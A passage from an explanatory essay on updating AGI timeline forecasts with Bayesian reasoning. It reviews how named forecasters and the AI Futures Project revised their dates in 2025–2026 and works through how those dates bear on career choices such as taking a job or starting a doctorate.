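Before the result is known, the forecaster has a 53% chance of moving to 60% and a 47% chance of moving to 17%. The weighted average is 0.53 × 60% + 0.47 × 17%, or 40%, which is her present forecast. The average always equals the present forecast. Here, the 40% consists of a 32% chance that AGI comes fast and the model passes, and an 8% chance that AGI comes fast and the model misses, and the weighted average adds the two back together. This rule, called conservation of expected evidence, implies that if a pass would raise her forecast, a miss has to lower it.

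In the essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies the rule to the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. He noticed that many people became much more worried after trying GPT-4. That makes sense for anyone who was surprised by how good it was, but people who had already expected AI to improve that much should have been worried beforehand.

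Carlsmith gives the example of a person who thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if not, at 10%. Her forecast today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But if someone asks her, she may say 10%, because GPT-6 still feels abstract. Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In a 2021 report he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these imply that he would see only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI existed. He realised that he would be far more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

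The same check works for dates. Suppose someone gives the fast scenario a 20% chance, but agrees that the 40-hour test has a 53% chance of a pass and says that a pass would raise her forecast to 60%. Her current forecast is too low, because even if a miss would lower it to zero, the average of the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is 32%.

A forecaster's current probability also limits how likely she should think a large increase is. If she gives an event probability p, the chance that she will ever give it x times that probability is at most 1/x, because otherwise the average of her possible later forecasts would exceed p. So a forecaster who gives AGI by the end of 2029 a 10% chance should see at most a 20% chance that new evidence will ever bring her to 50%. If she expects the next few models to convince her, her forecast should already be higher.

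The direction of a change can still be predictable. Carlsmith imagines being 99% sure who won an election, just before he opens the newspaper. He will almost certainly become slightly more confident, but there is a 1% chance that he will become much less confident. People should usually expect to move towards what they already believe, so a person who thinks AGI before 2030 is unlikely should expect to find it less and less likely as the years go by. If her probability keeps rising instead, she may have been underreacting to the evidence.

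There are exceptions, such as one that Carlsmith borrows from Katja Grace. A person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that the waterfall is deadly if it exists, so her chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. She will probably see no sign, and her chance of dying will then rise to 10%, even though she still expects to survive. Median dates can also drift predictably (see section 5), because conservation applies only to the probability of a stated event, such as AGI by the end of 2029.

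Carlsmith warns against using the rule to defend an old number. Someone afraid of flying knows that she will overestimate the chance of a crash once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate today because of that. And if a past forecast was careless, it is better to say "oops" and correct it than to move slowly to stay consistent. Bayes' rule only moves probability between the hypotheses on the forecaster's list. When something happens that all of them made very unlikely, as the speed-up at Anthropic was under Lifland and colleagues' model, she should suspect that the list is missing a better hypothesis.

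### How much a forecast should move in total

Outsiders can check whether someone's forecasts move too much without knowing what evidence she saw. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) compares movement, the sum of the squared changes in her probability, with the fall in her uncertainty. It measures uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is her probability, which is largest at 50% and zero when she is certain. If she follows Bayes' rule, movement and the fall in uncertainty are equal on average.

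The 40-hour test shows how this works:

| | Chance | Probability of fast | Squared change from 0.40 | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the result | – | 0.40 | – | 0.240 |
| Pass | 53% | 0.60 | 0.042 | 0.239 |
| Miss | 47% | 0.17 | 0.053 | 0.141 |
| Average after the result | | 0.40 | 0.047 | 0.193 |

The expected movement and the expected fall in uncertainty (0.240 − 0.193) are both 0.047. A pass hardly reduces her uncertainty, since 60% is about as far from certainty as 40%, so nearly all of the expected reduction comes from the possibility of a miss.

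The forecaster's uncertainty will fall from 0.24 to zero by the time she knows whether AGI arrived by the end of 2029, so she should expect a total movement of 0.24. Suppose she goes from 40% to 60% after an impressive launch, returns to 40% after a disappointing one, and repeats this cycle twice more. Each of the six moves adds 0.04, so her total movement is already 0.24, but she is back at 40% and no more certain than when she started. That pattern suggests that she is overreacting to each launch or forgetting what she knew before it. Too little movement for the certainty gained suggests the opposite faults, such as ignoring evidence against a first impression.

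The test is weak for a single forecaster because unusual runs of evidence happen. If she starts at 50%, her total movement would have to exceed 2.69 before we could reject Bayesian updating with 95% confidence using Augenblick and Rabin's simple bound. That is about 67 swings of 20 points, though they think the true cutoff is about half as high. The test also can't be used on a forecaster's expected date, because dates lack the fixed 0 to 1 scale of probabilities and could move by decades on one piece of news without any error.

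The test is more informative about groups. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to over 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events and found that the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who revised their forecasts too much on one question tended to do so on others. Prices on a large sports betting market came close to passing the test.

### Whether small, frequent changes are better

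*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied how 515 people revised their answers to 481 questions in a geopolitical forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. It scored accuracy as 2(1 − f)², where f is the probability a person gave to what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.5.

People who made small, frequent changes scored 0.29 on average, and people who made large, infrequent ones scored 0.43. A typical participant made two forecasts per question and moved 20 percentage points at a time, while superforecasters made about five and moved 11 points. People who re-entered old forecasts unchanged tended to be slightly less accurate.

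Forecasters who made smaller changes were more accurate mainly because their first forecasts were better and needed less correction, so their success doesn't mean everyone should make smaller changes. Frequent updaters started out no better than others but improved as they took in news. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the scores with each change shrunk by up to 30%, the final forecasts were up to 4% worse, while enlarging the changes by 20–30% made them 0.3% better. About an hour of training, given to participants chosen at random, improved accuracy by 8–10% and made changes 12% smaller. The trainers taught people to start from base rates and to combine several sources, but never told anyone to make small changes.

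So by one measure these forecasters moved slightly too little, while Augenblick and Rabin found too much movement in a similar group. One possible explanation is that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found this pattern in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets (*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, 2021). Someone who follows AI closely sees weak evidence nearly every week and strong evidence perhaps a few times a year, so she could easily make both errors.

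The tournament is an imperfect guide to forecasting AGI. Half of its questions closed within about 81 days, and the relevant news was often subtle. Atanasov and colleagues caution that small changes to a forecast may not indicate skill when information arrives in a few large steps, as in drug trials. METR's reports arrive in much the same way, so a careful forecaster may sometimes have to change a forecast by 20 percentage points at once.

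### Choosing what to watch

A forecaster can estimate in advance how useful a test is likely to be. She can score it by the expected movement from the previous calculation, which weights how much each result would change her forecast by how likely that result is. Here are three tests of the fast scenario, again with invented chances.

| Event by the end of 2027 | Chance if fast | Chance if medium | Chance if long | Expected movement |
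|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new model sets a record on a popular benchmark | 99% | 97% | 95% | 0.002 |
| An AI company replaces nearly all its human researchers with AI | 10% | 1% | 0% | 0.013 |
| The 80% time horizon reaches 40 hours | 80% | 50% | 20% | 0.047 |

A record on a benchmark is nearly useless as evidence because it will probably happen in every scenario. Replacing the researchers would raise the probability of the fast scenario to 93%, but it probably won't happen, and if it doesn't, the forecast would fall by only two points. The 40-hour test scores highest because its result is uncertain and the probability of that result differs between scenarios. But for the forecaster who put the chances at 80%, 70% and 60%, its score falls from 0.047 to 0.006. She would learn more from a test of messy work, such as the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of freelance projects that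 AI completes.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find informative questions systematically, though about the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100, not the date of AGI. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the probability of extinction, named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that estimate a lot, and gave the new probability for each event. These answers form a conditional tree, a diagram in which each event leads to a revised probability. The researchers turned the interviews into 75 precise questions, and eight forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds.

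Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. But even the best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments responding ineffectively, would remove only about 6% of the forecasters' uncertainty about extinction by 2100. A question about revenue from deep learning would remove 1.7%, and one about a famous bet on the Turing test would remove 0.3%. By the same measure, the 40-hour test would remove about 15% of the uncertainty about the fast scenario. The figures aren't closely comparable, because extinction by 2100 is a much more distant event, but the gap is a reason to wonder whether the invented chances make the test look more informative than it is.

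The study was small, and the eight forecasters made some judgements in under a minute. It also measured how much people think an event would change their minds, which may differ from how much it would actually change them. The interviewers noticed that experts tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events rather than more probable ones. The second test in the table has this weakness.

The experts in the study thought that a serious warning from AI's behaviour would make extinction more likely, since it would show that AI is dangerous. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study argued that the warning might also frighten governments into acting, which would make extinction less likely. Forecasts of AGI face the same difficulty. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, was evidence of what AI could do, but it also led OpenAI to pause some of its training. A forecaster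 has to include both effects when she decides how likely an event is in each scenario.

An indicator is also more useful if people know what level of it would matter, so Lifland and colleagues now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, to time horizons when they forecast the Automated Coder. In August 2026 Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2x and guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to about 20x. He assumes that the gain above 1x doubles every five months. Rising from 1 to 19 would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. The level required is clearer for uplift than for time horizons, but current uplift is harder to measure because the estimate comes partly from surveys in which staff probably exaggerate.

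### Common mistakes

The most tempting mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose that a model passes the 40-hour test and also does very well on a second coding benchmark, and that the chances of the second result in the three scenarios are again 80%, 50% and 20%. If the two results were independent within each scenario, the second would raise the probability of the fast scenario from 60% to 75%, and a third such result would raise it to 84%. But a model that can do week-long software tasks will probably do well on other coding tests whichever scenario is true. The forecaster should therefore ask how likely the second result is given the first. If it is about equally likely in all three scenarios, she should stay at 60%.

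If a new model performs as both the fast and slow trends predicted, it should barely change a forecast, however impressive it is to use. Forecasters can overreact to launches because they feel like news even when everyone expected them. But some results should change a forecast substantially even if the forecaster thought them likely. She gave the 40-hour test a 53% chance of being passed, and a pass still moves her forecast by 20 points because it is much more likely in some scenarios than in others.

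Forecasters can easily miss evidence that consists of nothing happening. Companies announce records, but nobody announces that the time horizon is still 25 hours. A forecaster who reacts only to announcements will raise her probability after each success and never lower it, which violates conservation of expected evidence. Writing down a deadline for a result helps because she then knows when to count its absence as a miss. She also needs a rule for when METR can give only a lower bound, as it did for the Mythos preview's 50% horizon. A lower bound alone is more likely if AI is improving fast, so she shouldn't record it as a miss.

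People also mistake a one-time jump in capability for faster progress. When a horizon arrives earlier than most forecasters expected, as Todd found the three-hour one did, it takes several more models to tell which has happened. The difference matters a great deal for AGI forecasts. Suppose the doubling time is seven months. A model with twice the expected horizon brings every later milestone forward by seven months. If the doubling time itself falls to four months, a work-year horizon arrives 28 months earlier.

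Finally, a forecast can change because the forecaster has changed the question. Someone who forgot that the 40-hour test requires 80% success could see a 40-hour horizon at 50% success and record a pass a year too early. METR has also introduced new tasks and corrected its calculations, so the forecaster should write down which set of tasks and which success rate she means. Similarly, if she switches from LEAP's definition of AGI to that of the *Nature* article, her probability that AGI exists may jump to nearly 100% even though she has learned nothing new about AI. She can adopt the new definition, but she should make a second forecast for it and keep updating the first.

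## How forecasters changed their AGI dates from 2024 to 2026

Many forecasters moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin recorded a video explaining why so many experts had later dates than a year before, but opinion was already shifting back by the time he published it. A reversal like this may mean that people are reacting to headlines, or that careful forecasters are responding to evidence that has changed direction.

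At the start of 2025, there were decent arguments for expecting a large jump in AI capabilities. Companies were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning, and Ryan Greenblatt thought AI might reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. The best model in August fell well short of that. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. Progress was somewhat faster than before but included no very large jumps, so people who had put a lot of probability on one had reason to move their AGI dates later.

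### Nikola Jurkovic

In December 2024 Nikola Jurkovic, who writes about AI risk on the forum LessWrong, put his median date for AGI at the end of 2027. By AGI he meant AI that can do 95% of the remote labour that existed in 2022. In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, he expected AI to do most two-hour software tasks competently by the end of 2025 and multi-day ones by the end of 2026, and to take over most of the work at the leading company during 2027.

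On 12 February 2026 he moved his median to the end of 2029. He said his numerical predictions for 2025 had been a bit too high, and the progress that did occur had affected AI research and adoption less than he expected. On 17 November 2026 he moved his median back to around the end of 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown, and gave METR's assessment of Anthropic as his main reason.

The benchmark results behind the February move were weak evidence. Jurkovic thought his 2025 predictions had held up "pretty well". He had overestimated scores on FrontierMath and, slightly, on two other tests. But a score a few points below the forecast is almost as likely if AGI is three years away as if it is five. He had written in the original post that even if AI reached the scores he predicted, this would be little evidence of when AGI would arrive, because benchmark results and real-world effects were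 only loosely connected. The missing real-world effects were better evidence, because if AI were going to do nearly all remote work by the end of 2027, it should probably have been speeding up research noticeably by the end of 2025.

Part of the two-year shift may simply reflect the passage of time. If the chance of AGI is the same every year, 14 months without AGI move the median date 14 months later, leaving only ten months for new evidence to explain. But in Jurkovic's story, AGI arrived after a long build-up, so he probably expected 2025 to pass without it. In that case, the passage of time explains much less of the shift.

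In February he had moved his date later because AI was speeding up research less than he had expected. The November evidence included METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic a great deal, so it was consistent for him to move the date earlier again. Whether two years was the right amount depends on how much he should trust METR's assessment, since its most informative evidence is redacted.

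Jurkovic's dates for superintelligence are easy to confuse with his AGI dates. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) gives a median of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows AI down. He had earlier said mid-2029 in a reply to a reader of the first post, largely because he was allowing for treaties, pauses, sabotage and war. The later forecast leaves those out, so the gap between the two dates overstates how much his view of the technology changed.

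### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project has published more of its reasoning than any other group, which makes its revisions easier to judge. These median dates reflect its forecasters' overall views, not just the model's output.

| Published | Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | Automated Coder, Lifland | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | mid-2032 | 2031 (Kokotajlo) |
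| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | end of 2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | – | – | probably in 2027 (all authors) |

Kokotajlo's date for the Superhuman AI Researcher came forward by at least a year. His August date for the Automated Coder and his November date for the Superhuman AI Researcher both fall in 2027, but comparing them would understate the change because the Automated Coder is the easier milestone.

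The largest revision came before any of these. The model behind *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, dated a "superhuman coder", a slightly higher bar than the Automated Coder, to 2027 or 2028. The December 2025 model, run with Lifland's estimates, moved it about five years later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks the change down:

- about two years because AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated
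- about one year because compute and staff grow more slowly
- about one year because experiments need compute as well as people
- about one year from revised parameters, of which 0.6 years came from 80% horizons growing more slowly than expected

Most of the change in the forecast came from correcting the model. The old version inadvertently assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find, and a bug exaggerated how much early AI would help. Bayes' rule doesn't limit how far a forecast should move when someone finds a mistake in it, and mistakes should be fixed immediately. In 2025, the old model gave December 2028 with Lifland's settings, but he used 2030 because he suspected the model had errors he hadn't found.

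In December 2025 Kokotajlo listed the evidence that would change his mind, which makes his later revisions easier to trust. The list included the growth of time horizons, better measurements of how much AI speeds up coding, and whether AI revenue grew fourfold or only twofold in 2026. He thought it more likely than not that benchmark trends would slow within a year or two. By April they hadn't, and he and Lifland both moved their forecasts well over a year earlier. The continued trends helped distinguish earlier dates from later ones, because he had expected a slowdown if the later dates were right.

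Two details of those revisions are less reassuring. In December Kokotajlo also mentioned private information and said he expected his next revision to be towards earlier dates. If he expected that, he should already have moved his forecast earlier, unless he also saw a small chance of a large revision towards later dates. In April he used Claude Opus 4.6 as evidence twice, as a new point on the horizon trend and as the reason to cut the horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one. That is legitimate only if the model seemed more capable to him than its measured horizon implied.

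Cotra revised her forecast in the same weeks, and her revision is easier to check because she had recorded percentiles. On 14 January, her median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By 5 March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged this much too conservative because METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Doubling every four months from there would give 74 hours by the end of the year. But METR's confidence interval started at 5.3 hours, which at the same rate would give 33 hours, within her original range. She noted the noise in the estimate herself, and it is a good reason to have raised her median without discarding the old range.

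Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* attributes a similar revision to one wrong estimate. Its author had expected AI's time horizon on easy-to-check software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thinks it is about 20 times as long. But he thinks the horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies is only a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks. Evidence like this should change a forecast of automated coding much more than a forecast of AGI.

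The August update moved Lifland's date only slightly, but it also changed what was being forecast. Lifland and colleagues had never been clear about whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and they now made every forecast conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. That change could explain some of the difference between the April and August dates. Kokotajlo became a little more confident because three methods gave similar answers, though Lifland and colleagues admit they may have chosen inputs that fitted what they already believed.

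Their uncertainty narrowed as their dates moved earlier. The AI Futures Project had predicted this, telling a reader that earlier dates would probably make its forecasters slightly more confident, while later dates might spread the probability over more years because compute and staff will grow more slowly further ahead. Lifland's 90th percentile for the Automated Coder moved from 2085 in the December forecast to October 2070 in the August one. Kokotajlo's 90th percentile in August was April 2030, which made little allowance for the approach as a whole being wrong.

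### Whether the November move was proportionate

Lifland's change in November was larger than Kokotajlo's. In August he gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. If that meant 20% by the end of 2027, his chance for a Superhuman AI Researcher by then was probably no higher, since that milestone comes later in the group's model. In November he thought a Superhuman AI Researcher was likely by the end of 2027. A rise from 20% to 50% is a change from odds of 1:4 to even odds, so the new evidence had to be at least four times as probable if a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives by then as if it doesn't.

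METR's finding could be that strong if AI caused most of the acceleration. If the acceleration instead came from Anthropic benefiting late from reinforcement learning, the same test scores would be nearly as likely either way. Lifland and colleagues say METR's report influenced them most, among many other things.

They also infer that AI's contribution to research is now five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August they had estimated that real progress was at 70–90% of the scenario's pace overall, with AI's effect on research well behind most of the other measures. Either something changed quickly in the next three months, or at least one of the two estimates is far off. Jurkovic's sequel uses the same comparison with the scenario, so his revision and theirs are not independent support for an early date.

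### Why the model gave the speed-up less than 4%

In August even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up overall progress by 1.7x or more in November. The low figure has no settled explanation, but rough arithmetic with his inputs makes it unsurprising. In August he estimated that AI was speeding up programmers by 2x and that the gain over 1x was doubling every five months, which implies about 2.5x by November. If researchers and compute matter equally, as in the illustration in section 3, progress 1.7 times as fast requires people to be 2.9 times as productive at all their research, and coding is only part of that research.

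The input may have been too low. In Anthropic's April survey, staff estimated an average coding speed-up of 4x, and Kokotajlo used 2x partly because people tend to exaggerate such gains. Mowshowitz points out that six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic's document for Opus 5.5 already estimated that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast. He thinks many of the November updates made up for earlier failures to update, though he also worries that some people then overreacted.

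A forecaster who sees a result that her model gave a 4% chance has to decide whether to doubt the model or the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that METR would report a 1.7x speed-up 70% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. If she fully trusted her model, she should raise the probability that the speed-up is real from 4% to only 23%, and conclude that METR's report is probably wrong. If she had instead given the model 70% of the weight and kept 30% for the possibility that it was missing something, in which case a real speed-up had a 40% chance, her starting probability would have been about 15%, and METR's report would raise it to 55%.

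The lesson is to set aside that weight before the surprise. Lifland and Brendan Halstead did allow for unknown errors in their overall dates, but mostly as a reason to expect the Automated Coder later. For example, the model gave a 70% chance that it would arrive by January 2030, and Halstead lowered this to 60%. The error that turned up in November was a reason to expect it earlier.

### The Metaculus crowd

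In late October 2026, the Metaculus medians were September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for the harder question. The second date is close to that of a December 2025 aggregate of Metaculus and Manifold forecasts, which gave even odds of AGI by 2030. The aggregate mixes several questions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the crowd's forecast changed little while Kokotajlo brought his date for the Automated Coder forward by more than two years. Both October medians predate METR's assessment, so they don't reflect any reaction to it.

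A crowd's date for weakly general AI can move later while individual forecasters move theirs earlier, without either being wrong. One system has to pass all four tests from section 1, which include a Turing test and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. AI companies gain little by running all four on one system, so the date depends partly on whether anyone does. Each month without a result removes some probability from the early dates and moves the median later. Evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic does little to offset this, because it has almost no bearing on whether anyone will run the tests.

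The crowd's October median date for these modest tests was only about three months before Jurkovic's November median for AI that can do nearly all remote work. The dates are this close partly because the crowd and Jurkovic disagree, and partly because the crowd's date includes the wait for someone to run and verify the tests.

A crowd's median also barely moves when people who were already far from the middle change their forecasts. A forecaster who had most of her probability before the crowd's date can move it several years earlier and hardly shift the median. And because the median comes without reasons, an outsider can't tell whether a change reflects new evidence, the passage of time or a different set of people answering. That makes it hard to judge whether any particular change was proportionate.

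### What a reversal can prove

Jurkovic ended up where he started, as a perfectly rational forecaster easily could. Suppose he gave AGI by the end of 2027 a 50% chance in December 2024, 25% in February 2026 and 50% again in November. (The 25% is invented, since he published only medians.) If evidence arrives in small steps until the answer is known, a perfectly rational forecaster who starts at 50% has a two-thirds chance of dropping to 25% at some point, and then a one-half chance of climbing back to 50%. So about a third of such forecasters would drop to 25% or lower and then return to 50%.

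One such sequence therefore can't show that a person is irrational, and it has far less movement than Augenblick and Rabin's test requires. Combining data from several forecasters would normally help, but it helps much less here because they read the same reports.

A long run of revisions in the same direction would be more worrying than a reversal, because it suggests that the forecaster keeps underreacting to evidence. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier in all three of its 2026 updates. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, all three would match a quarter of the time, so the run doesn't prove underreaction. But median dates normally drift later when nothing happens, and Kokotajlo had said in advance which way he expected to move. If the next few updates also move the dates earlier, the group should ask whether its forecasts are still too late.

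## How the date of AGI bears on career choices

Someone choosing a course or a job can't wait for forecasters to agree on when AGI will arrive. She can estimate what each option would be worth if AGI came early and if it came late, then average the two values, weighted by their probabilities. The option with the highest average, or expected value, can differ from the one that looks best if she assumes AGI will arrive on her median date.

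### A job or a doctorate

Suppose a graduate wants to help make AI safe. In January 2027 she can either start relevant work (option A) or begin a five-year doctorate (option B). The values in the table are illustrative and represent how much good she would do. The probabilities come from Todd, who gives 40% to the fast scenario, in which AGI arrives by the end of 2029, and 60% to the medium and long scenarios together (section 5).

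| | Fast (40%) | Otherwise (60%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: start relevant work now | 5 | 6 | 5.6 |
| B: five-year doctorate | 1 | 10 | 6.4 |

If AGI comes soon, option A gives her up to three years of useful work, while option B, the doctorate, leaves her with a half-finished thesis. If AGI comes later, the doctorate lets her do research she couldn't otherwise do. The doctorate scores higher, 6.4 to 5.6, despite a 40% chance that it turns out to be nearly worthless.

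Planning for the median date would have led her to the opposite choice. Under Todd's probabilities, the median is mid-2031, about six months before she would finish, so a graduate who treated that date as certain would reject the doctorate. But she has about a 48% chance of finishing before AGI arrives, and the doctorate is worth most in those cases. (The value of 10 is itself an average, since a doctorate is worth far more if AGI arrives in 2045 than if it arrives in 2031.)

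### The break-even probability

The break-even probability is the probability p of the fast scenario at which the two options are equally good. To find it, she sets their expected values equal:

5p + 6(1 − p) = 1p + 10(1 − p)

The solution is B's advantage if AGI comes later, divided by the sum of that advantage and A's advantage if AGI comes fast:

p = (10 − 6) / [(5 − 1) + (10 − 6)] = 50%

She should choose the doctorate if she gives the fast scenario less than 50%, and the job if she gives it more. She doesn't need a precise forecast, because someone who says 10% should make the same choice as someone who says 45%. Todd's 40% could cross the threshold, since he says his numbers can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. But a mistake near the threshold makes little difference. At 55%, the job scores 5.45 and the doctorate 5.05.

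Her guesses about the values are at least as shaky as her forecast. These variations, also illustrative, show how far the threshold moves.

| Change to the example | A: fast / otherwise | Training: fast / otherwise | Break-even probability | Better choice at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 / 6 | 1 / 10 | 50% | Doctorate |
| She is 20% better suited to the job | 6 / 7.2 | 1 / 10 | 36% | Job |
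| She is 20% better suited to the doctorate | 5 / 6 | 1.2 / 12 | 61% | Doctorate |
| She can leave the doctorate early and start work | 5 / 6 | 3 / 10 | 67% | Doctorate |
| A two-year course replaces the doctorate | 5 / 6 | 4 / 9 | 75% | Course |

A modest difference in personal fit is enough to reverse the choice. In *Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world*, a first-year student argues that skill and interest make up for lost time, because nobody keeps working well for years at something that doesn't engage them. The graduate can also learn about her fit by trying research, and a month of that would probably help her decide more than a month of reading forecasts.

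Being able to leave makes the doctorate safer only if she notices in time that AGI is close, so she needs a review point (section 11). Leaving is also harder for some students than the table assumes, such as those whose visas depend on their enrolment.

The two-year course beats the job when the probability of the fast scenario is below 75%, and beats the doctorate when it is above 25%. If Todd's 40% could be anything from 15% to 65%, the course is the best option over most of that range, and at 15% it scores only slightly lower than the doctorate (8.25 against 8.65). In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Todd said that even people without a background in AI can move into policy, communications or operations work on AI risk within a couple of months. He also said that many of the organisations 80,000 Hours surveyed had trouble filling operations roles, such as management, hiring and accounting.

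### When the work has to pay off

Many kinds of valuable work take years to produce results. In his Forethought essay, Ord's examples include founding a research field, writing a book, changing careers and rising through a large organisation or a government. The date of AGI affects the value of such work much more than the value of a job in which someone is useful within months. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives similar examples from education and politics. Outreach to school and college students is worth much less if AGI arrives in 2027 than in 2035 or 2045. Supporting a candidate for a junior office is also worth more if AGI arrives later, because she has time to move on to a more powerful office.

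The deadline for useful work may fall after AGI arrives. Ord counts the time until transformative AI, which could come later than AGI. Jurkovic allows for about a year after AGI when people and AI still work together, though he doubts that this changes what people should do now. If people can still contribute for some time after AGI, a long project is a little less risky than its completion date suggests.

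Early work in AI safety and governance may also be worth more because few people are doing it, and Ord expects more to join later. He thinks this advantage sometimes outweighs the risk that a project finishes too late. In the example, making work done now worth 20% more has the same effect as being 20% better suited to the job, and lowers the break-even probability to 36%.

Neglect can also be a reason to choose slower work. Ord thinks that governments prepare too little for early AGI, but that people already working on AI risk may focus on it too much. If so, a newcomer to the field might contribute more by working on something that takes ten years, even if she thinks AGI will probably come sooner.

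### How fast a person is improving

Career capital means the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that help a person achieve more later. Todd uses it to explain why a fresh graduate and a senior government official should time their impact differently. The official already has influence she can use this year, while the graduate has little but may have several times as much after a few years of training.

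A simple model shows how this interacts with the date. Let g be the rate at which another year of preparation raises the value of a person's work, and h the chance that AGI arrives during that year and makes the preparation useless. Another year is worthwhile if:

(1 + g)(1 − h) > 1

Todd's probabilities imply a yearly chance of AGI arriving of about 16% from 2027 to 2029, so another year of preparation is worthwhile only if it raises the value of a person's work by at least 19%. A graduate who becomes 50% more useful each year should keep preparing, because 1.5 times the 0.84 chance that AGI doesn't arrive that year is 1.26, which is more than 1. An official who would gain only 5% should act now, because 1.05 × 0.84 is 0.88. If the yearly chance falls to 11% after 2029, preparation needs to add only 12% a year.

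In the model, a person contributes once, when she has finished preparing. Most people do some good while they are still learning, and they keep learning on the job. Beard, a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, encourages people to think of a job as one of many ways to get good at solving a problem. A job that teaches as much as a course lets a person contribute now and prepare to contribute more later. The model is most useful for preparation that produces nothing until it ends, such as earning a credential.

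### Skipping steps or starting long projects

In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic advises readers to "speedrun everything". Someone who plans to do one thing so that she can do another later should consider doing the later thing now. For example, a person who intends to spend a year at an unrelated machine-learning company to get the credentials for a job at an AGI company could apply to the AGI company now. He adds that the only work that matters is work that has to happen before AGI, because AGI can do the rest.

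The advice in the example is good whatever the date of AGI. Applying takes a few days and could save her a year, and a rejection may show her what she lacks. The advice is weaker when the intermediate step would teach her something she needs. Jurkovic says that outsiders without much financial, social or intellectual capital won't have much influence over what happens, which is a reason to build such capital if there is time.

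In November 2026, after moving his median for AGI back to the end of 2027, Jurkovic argued that most nontechnical people working on AI safety should switch to projects that could slow or pause AI development within 6 to 12 months, such as persuading AI companies or lobbying California's government. His advice follows fairly naturally from a median of early 2028 for superintelligence. But that median assumes no deliberate slowdown, so if the people who take his advice succeed, everyone else will have more time for long projects.

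Ord replies to this kind of reasoning with an example from his own work. A book takes about five years to have an effect, counting from the start of planning to a year or more after publication. He thinks there is about a 1-in-5 chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time, so the risk of being too late removes only a fifth of the book's expected value. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he grants that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value, but says this loss matters little if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative.

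A long project has some chance, q, of finishing too late to be worth anything. It has a higher expected value than a short project that is sure to finish in time if its value when completed in time is more than 1/(1 − q) times the short project's value.

| Chance of coming too late | How many times more valuable the long project must be |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |

Ord and Jurkovic could agree on this arithmetic and still give opposite advice. Someone with Jurkovic's forecast might put the chance that a project pays off too late at 80%. The project would then have to be at least five times as good as the next best to be worth choosing, and few are. Ord thinks it isn't unusual for a person's best option to be several times better than her second best. He guesses that when her best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after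 she allows for the date of AGI, so she should switch the other half of the time.

Ord's examples of success are less persuasive. In 2009 he and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ord also nearly decided against writing *The Precipice*, his book on risks to humanity, because he thought AGI might come too soon. Both projects had time to work because AGI didn't arrive, and he chose them as examples knowing how they had turned out. They show how much a long project can achieve, but not how likely a project that starts in 2027 is to finish in time.

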